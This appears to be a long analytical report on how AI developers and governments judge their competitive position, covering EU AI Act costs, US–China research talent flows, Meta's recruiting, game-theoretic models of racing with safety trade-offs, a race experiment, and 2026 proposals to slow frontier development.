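
The European start-up's complaint is correct, since it bears 14 times the burden of the American giant. But most of the difference comes from the start-up's size. The American start-up bears nearly as much unless it stays out of Europe, which is much easier for it than for a company whose customers are there. European companies may therefore be mistaking a problem of small companies for a problem of European ones, although the two are hard to separate because Europe has no AI company as large as Google or Microsoft.

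Legislators can reduce the fixed cost for small companies, and the EU has tried to. The changes to the Act listed by Addleshaw Goddard (2026) include wider exemptions for "small mid-caps", which are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure what they cost or compare the burden companies perceive with the burden they bear. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected suppliers to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. These were forecasts from the institution that wanted the law, and averages don't show how costs differ between a company's first system and its tenth.

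Enforcement can also make a shared rule unequal. National authorities enforce parts of the AI Act, so a company in a country with a strict authority may face more checks than a competitor elsewhere. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes changes that include a larger role for the AI Office, the EU's central regulator, and this could narrow such differences. The EU will still find it easier to fine a company with offices and bank accounts in Europe than a foreign developer that only publishes its model online.

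### When the complaint is lobbying

Companies and officials who complain about regulation often get some of what they want. The European companies asked for a two-year delay, and the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. After critics objected to Trump's draft order, the access period was cut by two thirds. The complaints may not have caused these changes, since the EU had also acknowledged problems in implementing the Act. Even when companies expect a rule to leave their rank unchanged, they have reason to complain because it would still cost them money.

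Companies can also tell legislators something different from what they tell the public. Some of OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for industry-wide restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, who accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do "the very opposite". He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

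OpenAI may have objected to particular bills while sincerely wanting a common rule. In some models of competition, companies welcome limits that bind everyone. OpenAI's lobbying therefore doesn't show how its managers think an audit would affect the company's rank.

In reaction to the new vetting system, some in the industry now want to return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The Center for American Progress, which opposes the current system, considers Biden's requirements small by comparison. Companies may have exaggerated the burden of the earlier rules to get rid of them, or may have noticed how light it was only after a heavier one replaced it. They may also prefer published rules to private requests.

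### Evidence that could separate belief from lobbying

The start of the EU's rules for high-risk AI in December 2027 is a good opportunity to test these claims. Before then, researchers could ask managers at European and American companies for confidential forecasts of what the rules will cost their own company and its rivals, and how the rules will change the gap between them. Two years later, the researchers could compare the forecasts with actual spending and market shares.

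The wording of the questions matters as much as the secrecy. Half of the managers could estimate how the rules will affect their own company's position, and the other half how the rules will affect a named rival's. In the trivia game, this change of wording reduced students' neglect of their opponents. The explanations predict different answers:

| Explanation | Public statement | Confidential forecast about own company | Confidential forecast about a named rival |
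|---|---|---|---|
| The complaint is correct | We will lose ground | Loses ground | Gains ground, because it is larger or sells less in Europe |
| Egocentrism and focalism | We will lose ground | Loses ground, even against similar rivals | Gains less ground than the first forecast implies |
| Lobbying | We will lose ground | Little change | Little change |

Managers may not trust a promise of confidentiality, and those who repeat a lobbying message for years may come to believe it. Budgets written before a company starts campaigning against a rule would be better evidence of what it expects than its managers' confidential answers. If a company publicly warns that a rule will cripple it but budgets almost nothing for compliance and expects its market share to grow, it probably does not believe the warning.

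Investment decisions are harder to interpret. A European developer that moves its headquarters to California still has to follow the AI Act when it sells in Europe, so the move is weak evidence that the Act handicaps it. It may have moved to be closer to investors or staff. Delaying a product in Europe while selling it elsewhere is stronger evidence, because the company gives up revenue. But a large company might accept that loss for a few months to pressure legislators, so researchers would also need to check whether smaller companies, which have less influence and are less able to afford the loss, delay their products too.

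## Scarce researchers and engineers

When a researcher leaves an AI developer, a rival often gains one. Suppose developer A employs 100 leading researchers and developer B employs 80. If a shortage of graduates leaves each with 10 fewer people, A's advantage stays at 20. If B instead hires 10 people from universities, the advantage falls to 10, and if B hires them from A, the advantage disappears. A developer that blames a staff shortage for falling behind may therefore be right, even though its rivals face the same shortage.

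The shortage usually affects lower-paying employers more. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports a large shift of AI talent to top technology companies between 2005 and 2020, based on data on 150,000 computer scientists. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of these companies more strongly than a move to a university.

### Where leading researchers study and work

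Countries also compete for researchers, and observers used to think China was losing. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade but that most lived abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called America's ability to attract foreign talent one of its greatest advantages over China. It had found that 91% of Chinese students who earned doctorates in AI were still in the United States five years later.

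By 2025 opinion had shifted, and American and Chinese sources both described China as gaining on the United States in AI talent. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) warned that the American advantage was eroding. Chinese media were more positive about this. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that China's AI research workforce had grown from under 10,000 people in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024.

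The best data come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers at several think tanks have recorded where its authors earned their first degrees and where they work. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and the rest come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026).

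| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

About half of the rise in China's share since 2022 came from the growing proportion of authors who had studied there, and the other half from more of them working in China.

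The American share fell even though the number of authors in the United States rose. The 2019 study sampled 675 authors from 175 of the conference's 1,428 papers, which suggests a total of about 5,500 authors, about 3,200 of them at American institutions. In 2025 there were 25,677 authors, about 8,700 of them in the United States. The number in China rose from roughly 600 to 10,500. An American laboratory could have hired more top researchers than ever while the country's share of them fell.

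These figures probably understate America's strength in frontier AI, because companies keep more of their work secret than universities do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, although their share of notable new models kept growing. Peking University replaced Google as the top institution in the NeurIPS data, perhaps partly because Google's researchers were publishing less.

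### Arrivals and departures

Americans had more reason to worry about researchers who no longer came than about those who left. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up 100 Chinese-educated researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had left for Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called America's success in keeping them "honestly quite surprising", so even a specialist had expected more to leave.

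Figures on arrivals are easy to misread. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, but the underlying data measure net flow (arrivals minus departures). The 12-month average of net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. If these are monthly figures, even the peak added less than 2% a year to the 220,520 researchers and inventors in the United States, so a sharp fall takes years to change the total much. The summary also claims that the United States has more AI researchers than any other country, but the data leave out China.

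Journalists also misread a 30-to-one ratio in the Carnegie Endowment's study. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reported the ratio as meaning that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, only one had moved from there to China. The ratio compares Chinese-educated researchers in the United States with American-educated ones in China. It therefore leaves out Chinese researchers who returned home, such as Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023.

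### What DeepSeek's authors can show

Much of the American alarm came from Zegart and Johnston's study for the Hoover Institution, which traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 had never studied or worked outside China. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for one year. Only 15 of the 201 were in the United States in 2025. Zegart and Johnston concluded that American institutions were "steppingstones" for researchers who then strengthened Chinese AI.

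The study shows that a leading Chinese developer can recruit mostly at home. But it can't show how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because anyone who moved there and stayed was unlikely to write a paper for DeepSeek. Some of the career records also look doubtful, since they list a few DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. The database may have confused people with the same name.

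Zegart and Johnston also thought that many of DeepSeek's central researchers had stronger academic records than their American counterparts. They compared the 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers with all 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1 model. The DeepSeek group had a median of 501 citations and the OpenAI group had 338, but the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249.

In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution with two more papers, which brought the number of authors to 356. They wrote that most of their findings had sharpened. But the share of authors who had spent their whole careers in China fell from 55.2% to 53.5%, and the share with American experience rose from 24% to about 30%.

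Other writers claimed more than the data support. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China" and Chinese frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country. Johnston and Zegart's figures contradict the first claim, and Yang's career contradicts the second.

Americans were right that China's share of researchers was rising and that the flow of new arrivals had slowed, but they exaggerated the departures. Focalism is the more likely cause, as with the alarm over DeepSeek's models, because people were focusing on a successful Chinese company and those who had joined it. Researchers at universities and think tanks also stood to benefit from the alarm, since the usual recommendation was to spend more on education and research.

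### Meta's recruitment campaign

Meta spent heavily on recruitment in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new laboratory intended to build "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta disputed. He joined Meta that October.

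Two of Meta's early recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. Andrew Tulloch delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Meta kept hiring in the meantime. Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI early in 2026, joined Meta in August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

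Meta's models improved a great deal. In September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Only Meta's partners could use the version that earned this score at the time. Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026) reported that a newer model tied for second in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Meta released a cheap model, Muse Ember, which matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

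Mark Zuckerberg was right that Meta trailed in 2025, and the hiring campaign may well have helped it catch up. But Meta also had a new organisation and ample money for compute, so its improved ranking does not prove that a shortage of top researchers had been the main problem. Other developers' experience suggests that famous researchers matter less than their pay implies. xAI tied for first place on one index a few months after losing most of its founders, and OpenAI stayed among the leaders after losing dozens of researchers.

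A company that counts only the people it hopes to hire will also overestimate what high pay can achieve. Suppose five companies together employ 1,000 researchers, each paid $2 million a year. If one company offers $4 million and the others match it, nobody moves and the companies pay $2 billion more a year in total. Meta could expect to gain only if some rivals were unable or unwilling to match its offers. Thinking Machines, a much smaller company, lost Tulloch to Meta and Metz to OpenAI.

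Developers can judge a rival's shortage of researchers better than most of its other shortages, because the press reports when a well-known researcher changes jobs. They still see their own unfilled posts and rejected offers more clearly than their rivals', so they may wrongly conclude that they are shorter of researchers than their rivals are. Meta's hiring campaign does not show whether Zuckerberg made this mistake, since he has not published an estimate of other developers' shortages.

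### Visas

In 2025 the American government tightened visa rules for foreign talent, while the Chinese government loosened its own. In May the US State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". In September President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. In October China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers, which does not require a job offer. China has also offered foreign scientists generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

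Trump's order argued that companies were using H-1B visas to replace Americans, which discouraged Americans from scientific careers and endangered the country's leadership. It assumed that Americans could fill the gap. But only 13% of NeurIPS authors in 2025 had taken their first degree in the United States, and training a new researcher takes years. Protecting jobs was also a goal in itself, so the order is weak evidence that officials thought the country had enough AI researchers.

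In 2025, the United States had 87 of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, and China had 10. If all 100 had stayed in China, the United States would have had none. By this rough comparison, the American position relative to China improved by 177 researchers (87 gained, plus 90 that China lost). The usual argument for restricting Chinese students is that they may take what they learn back to China, but to cancel this benefit, each of the 10 who returned would have to contribute as much as about 18 additional researchers.

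Yang may have done so by founding Moonshot. The sum also leaves out espionage and people who returned to China before 2019. But it shows why the Hoover Institution's researchers warned that visa restrictions could be counterproductive, even though they were alarmed about returning scientists.

Carnegie's study suggests that tighter American visa rules are one reason more Chinese researchers now work in China. The rule it refers to dates from 2020, before the rise began, but a student kept out that year might not have started publishing until several years later. China's growing AI industry has also created more good jobs at home.

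The Chinese government is right that it lacks foreign researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's percentages imply that only a few per cent of the NeurIPS authors working in China took their first degree elsewhere. But China overtook the United States in NeurIPS authors working there almost entirely with people it had educated itself, so the shortage has not held back its rise.

The effects of the latest restrictions may take time to show up in studies of leading researchers. An analyst quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, but students and mid-career engineers to move less.

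### When AI does some of the research

How much a shortage of researchers matters will also depend on whether AI makes each researcher more productive or replaces some of their work. In the invented example below, developer A has 100 researchers and developer B has 50. The figures show research output, where one unit is the output of one researcher working without AI.

| Effect of AI | A's output | B's output | Value of one more researcher |
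|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| Each researcher does five times as much | 500 | 250 | 5 |
| AI does the work of 400 researchers at each developer | 500 | 450 | 1 |
| AI does the work of 400 at A and 800 at B, which has more compute | 500 | 850 | 1 |

If AI multiplies what people can do, A keeps its two-to-one advantage and has good reason to pay more for staff. If AI replaces researchers, A's larger team matters much less and compute may decide who leads. China's growing supply of researchers would help it most in the first case. In the second, its shortage of chips could cancel the benefit.

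Meta was still recruiting well-known researchers in August 2026, which suggests that it expected them to remain valuable, though it may also have wanted to keep them from its rivals. Developers sell their coding tools to the public, so much of the productivity gain from these tools is available to competitors too. A manager who sees a team work twice as fast could easily mistake this shared benefit for a lead. The speedup would be an advantage only if rivals had weaker tools or less compute to run them.

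## How being ahead or behind changes caution: models and an experiment

A developer that thinks it is falling behind may pay more to hire researchers, as Meta did, but it may also spend less time testing its models. Misjudging its position could then endanger other people as well as its own profits. Most research on the choice between speed and safety uses mathematical models in which every competitor is rational. In an experiment, people faced this choice in a simplified race for small sums of money.

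### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. If it chose a safety level of *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% risk of disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

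Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). When µ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability and gain relatively little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice, for three levels of knowledge. For two teams with an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

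| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety would endanger a victory it might have had anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Two teams are more often close in capability than both very weak, so public knowledge is the most dangerous case when µ is large.

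Armstrong and colleagues summarised this too broadly, as a general rule that more information means more danger. More information can also reduce the risk. With enmity and µ both at 0.5, it falls from 78% when teams know only their own capability to 67% when they also know each other's. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing about anyone's capability, because nobody could tell how hard the task was. Developers now publish test scores, so they know much more about each other's models, except unreleased ones.

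### A leader that halves its own lead

When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead in capability, Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the follower must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal:

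*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*) × *s*, so *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the enmity is 0.8, the leader's capability is 1.4 and the follower's is 1.0. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. If it wrongly believes that the follower's capability is 1.2, it thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, so it cuts its safety level to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. The follower could not have caught up even with a safety level of zero, since its score would have been 1.0 against the leader's 1.15.

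The table repeats the calculation for other leads.

| True lead | Risk if the leader judges its lead correctly | Risk if it believes its lead is half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 0% |

When a leader underestimates its lead, the mistake does the most harm if the leader is just far enough ahead to be completely safe. It does little harm if the leader is much further ahead.

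Overestimating the lead can be dangerous too. If the leader in the example thinks it is 0.8 ahead, it chooses complete safety, and its score falls to 0.4. If the follower still chooses its equilibrium safety level of 0.1, it wins the race with a 90% risk of disaster. If the follower noticed the leader's mistake, it could win with a safety level just below 0.6, and the risk would be about 40%.

These examples add an error to a model that has none. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams with public information judge their positions correctly.

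### When luck helps to decide the winner

In the model above, the slightest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a race between two countries:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A country that scores 0.4 higher than its rival has a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 88% if *m* is 5 and 98% if *m* is 10.

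When luck matters a lot, cutting safety adds little to the chance of winning, so even close rivals are fairly careful. Public information then makes the race safer than private information does, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less. When a small lead is nearly decisive, close rivals cut safety drastically, and public information can become more dangerous than private information. In one set of simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity set at 0.9, this change came at an *m* of about 6.

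Whether an AI company should want to know its rivals' position therefore depends partly on how predictable research is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most early on. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the uncertainty shrank, American scientists became more secretive and the government spent far more to speed up the work.

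They also cite the missile gap, suggesting that the United States might have built missiles more slowly if the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few it had. But countries in their model never make a mistake like the American one, because they know the true range of a rival's possible capabilities even when they don't know its actual capability. American analysts had the wrong range. The United States was actually ahead, so it resembles the team that underestimated its lead. Building more missiles also differs from building them less safely.

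A country that is behind can still be cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap between rivals raised the risk when hostility was high and lowered it when hostility was low.

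### When resources are scarce

If developers need computing power for both safety and speed, a shared limit on it would affect both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks.

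Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also raises the risk that AGI is disastrous depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, each expects to gain from building AGI and may spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make disaster more likely. Limiting computing power could therefore make a small group of developers less safe and a large group safer.

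Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though building AGI has become a losing bet. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explained that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support rules for the whole industry because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". A company that understands its position therefore has a reason to welcome a limit that a company worried only about its own losses would resist.

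Adding firms makes the race more dangerous in this model, because each spends a larger share of its budget on speed. Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In Polborn's model, players choose how far to push an activity that threatens them all if it crosses an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless.

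A setback that affects both teams can also make Armstrong and colleagues' race more dangerous when neither team misjudges its position, so less caution after a shared setback is not proof of bias. If a shortage takes 0.4 from both teams' capabilities, 1.4 and 1.0 become 1.0 and 0.6. The lead is still 0.4, and the leader's safety stays at 0.5. But if the shortage halves both capabilities, to 0.7 and 0.5, the lead shrinks to 0.2, and a leader that judges this correctly cuts its safety to 0.25.

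### When rivals can watch and respond

In most of the models above, each competitor chooses only once, so it cannot reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is great enough, restraint can last without a government to enforce it. The firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances only to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

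This arrangement works less well if firms can hide their latest AI models. The longer a firm can keep its progress secret, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break the arrangement. Information helps in this model because firms use it to respond to what their rivals do.

Even then, more transparency is not always better. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm decides when to stop permanently, without knowing whether its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is moderate, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first. If detection becomes faster still, early stopping becomes possible again.

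Sharing research has a different effect from sharing news about who is ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that immediately publish every finding that improves their models. None can get ahead, so none gains a commercial prize by hurrying, and all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real releases are late and incomplete.

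| Model | Conclusion | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Knowing rivals' capabilities often raises the danger | Teams choose once, and the highest score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Knowing them lowers the danger if luck matters enough | A country with a lower score can still win |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Limits on resources can raise or lower safety | Firms divide a budget between speed and safety |
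| Fudenberg and Koh | Hidden capabilities make restraint harder | Firms can respond to each other's speed |
| Gan | Publishing all findings slows the race | Published findings keep all laboratories level |

### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people played a race against each other. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant represented a technology company and chose each round between Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

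Unsafe development also paid better in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the game's money; if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, the game had a 20% chance of ending. When it ended, the player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

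Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race:

risk of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and was always the same for both players.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and 64% of the time at a 10% level that the researchers added later. A caption in the paper wrongly describes Unsafe choices as more common at the two higher levels.

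The prize may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one player instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units, with only a 10% risk of losing them even when the maximum is 90%. That player's average earnings are about 99 units, so a single Unsafe move is worthwhile if the rival doesn't respond by choosing Unsafe too.

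Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In the two fullest versions of the main analysis, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. The link was weaker, and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), in the analysis they had registered in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

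They also simulated a population of players with four simple strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. The simulation roughly reproduced how often people chose Unsafe at each level of risk. It fitted best when the simulated players behaved quite randomly, so it is weak evidence that real players followed these strategies.

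### What the experiment found about falling behind

The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table, converted from the paper's estimates, shows how a player's odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step further behind. Only one of the two versions of the analysis adjusted for the player's first-round choice.

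| Choices in the previous round | Ignoring the player's first-round choice | Allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | +27% | +34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | +4% | +8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | −19% | −16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | −22% | −19% |

Players who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe mainly when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was significant only in the version of the analysis that accounted for the first-round choice (p = 0.048), not in the other (p = 0.113). If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were behind became more careful. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences found that players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose Unsafe.

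The researchers also did not assign anyone to be behind. A player could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than the rival, so the players who trailed had already made different choices from those who led. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates do not show cause and effect.

The rules also gave losing players a good reason to choose Unsafe. Someone certain to lose faced no setback, and could earn 2 units instead of 0.6 in a round against an Unsafe rival. The researchers attribute the behaviour to fear of falling behind, but a player who understood the payoffs might do the same without that fear. An AI developer in second place still risks a setback, because its models can cause an accident.

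### Could a shared constraint make everyone less careful?

Because of the shared-circumstance effect, a limit on every developer could make all of them less careful. A chip shortage or a new rule might make each developer feel that it has lost ground, and developers that feel behind may take more risks. The experiments on students support the first step, but only the models and one fragile experimental result support the second.

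In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that underestimates its lead becomes less safe, while a follower that overestimates the gap becomes slightly safer. In the earlier example, a follower that thought it was 0.8 behind instead of 0.4 would raise its safety from 0.1 to 0.2. If a shared setback convinced both teams that they were 0.2 behind, each would choose the follower's safety level of only 0.05, and the winner would run a 95% risk. But that figure is unreliable, because a team that expects to lose has little reason to care which low level it chooses.

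Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the same conclusion. The arrangement relies on the leader pausing, so if both firms believe they are behind, both will race. But a firm that feels behind may prefer to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that when two firms' systems are likely to have the same faults, and testing before release is unreliable, a firm may let its rival go first and learn from what goes wrong.

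A rule can also limit risk directly, which a chip shortage does not. Suppose a law requires both teams in the earlier example to choose a safety level of at least 0.6. The leader is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead. Because it knows the follower cannot go below 0.6, it can choose 0.8 without expecting to lose. The risk of disaster is then 20%, compared with 75% for the same mistaken leader without the law. A common rule could make the race safer even if it made every team less confident of winning, provided that they all obeyed it.

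Gan's model suggests that a common rule could have a very large direct effect. In its main scenario, which is hypothetical and not a forecast, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming research to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on the share of computing power they use for research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. The laboratories in the model judge their positions correctly, so it can't show how much of the benefit would remain if they misjudged them.

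The race experiment does not test the argument either, because each player could see both companies' progress. Both players faced the same maximum risk, and they took fewer Unsafe steps when it was higher than 10%. But this risk penalised Unsafe choices, so it was a deterrent and not simply a setback for both players.

### An experiment that would test it

A proper test would have to hide the rival's progress. Pairs of players could advance by answering trivia questions, with some pairs getting easy questions and others hard ones. In every round, a player could choose Unsafe to gain an extra half step. The risk of a setback should apply to losers as well as winners, so that players who expected to lose would still have something to lose by choosing Unsafe.

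Before each choice, players would estimate how far ahead or behind they were and earn a small bonus for accuracy. Accurate estimates would average zero, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. The researchers could then check both halves of the argument by showing the rival's progress to a random half of the pairs. If a misjudged position makes people less careful, the results should look like this:

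| Questions | Rival's progress hidden | Rival's progress shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Players think they are ahead on average and choose Unsafe less often | Estimates average zero |
| Hard | Players think they are behind on average and choose Unsafe more often | Estimates average zero, and Unsafe is as common as with easy questions |

If hard questions led to more Unsafe choices even when players could see both positions, the cause would have to be something else, such as frustration or a sound calculation. Hard questions may leave most players with similar low scores, which would make an extra half step more likely to decide the race. The researchers should therefore choose easy and hard questions that produce the same spread of scores.

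Researchers could also change players' beliefs without changing their positions, by showing some players their rival's best round and others their rival's worst. Players who saw the best round should feel further behind. If they also chose Unsafe more often, that would be direct evidence that feeling behind reduces caution.

The test would need many participants, preferably several hundred in each condition. Fernández Domingos and Han had about 100 to 140 people at each level of risk, and the eight-point difference between the lowest level and the others was only just significant. An effect that works through people's beliefs could easily be smaller.

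## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In September 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic asked for limits on the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was the first, in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September. He expected AI to play a growing part in its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. He wrote that no laboratory had solved monitoring or alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

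Pachocki also said that OpenAI was still working towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He did not think, however, that greatly speeding up research was the right choice for researchers as a group. A developer can sincerely want a limit on all developers and still refuse to slow down alone.

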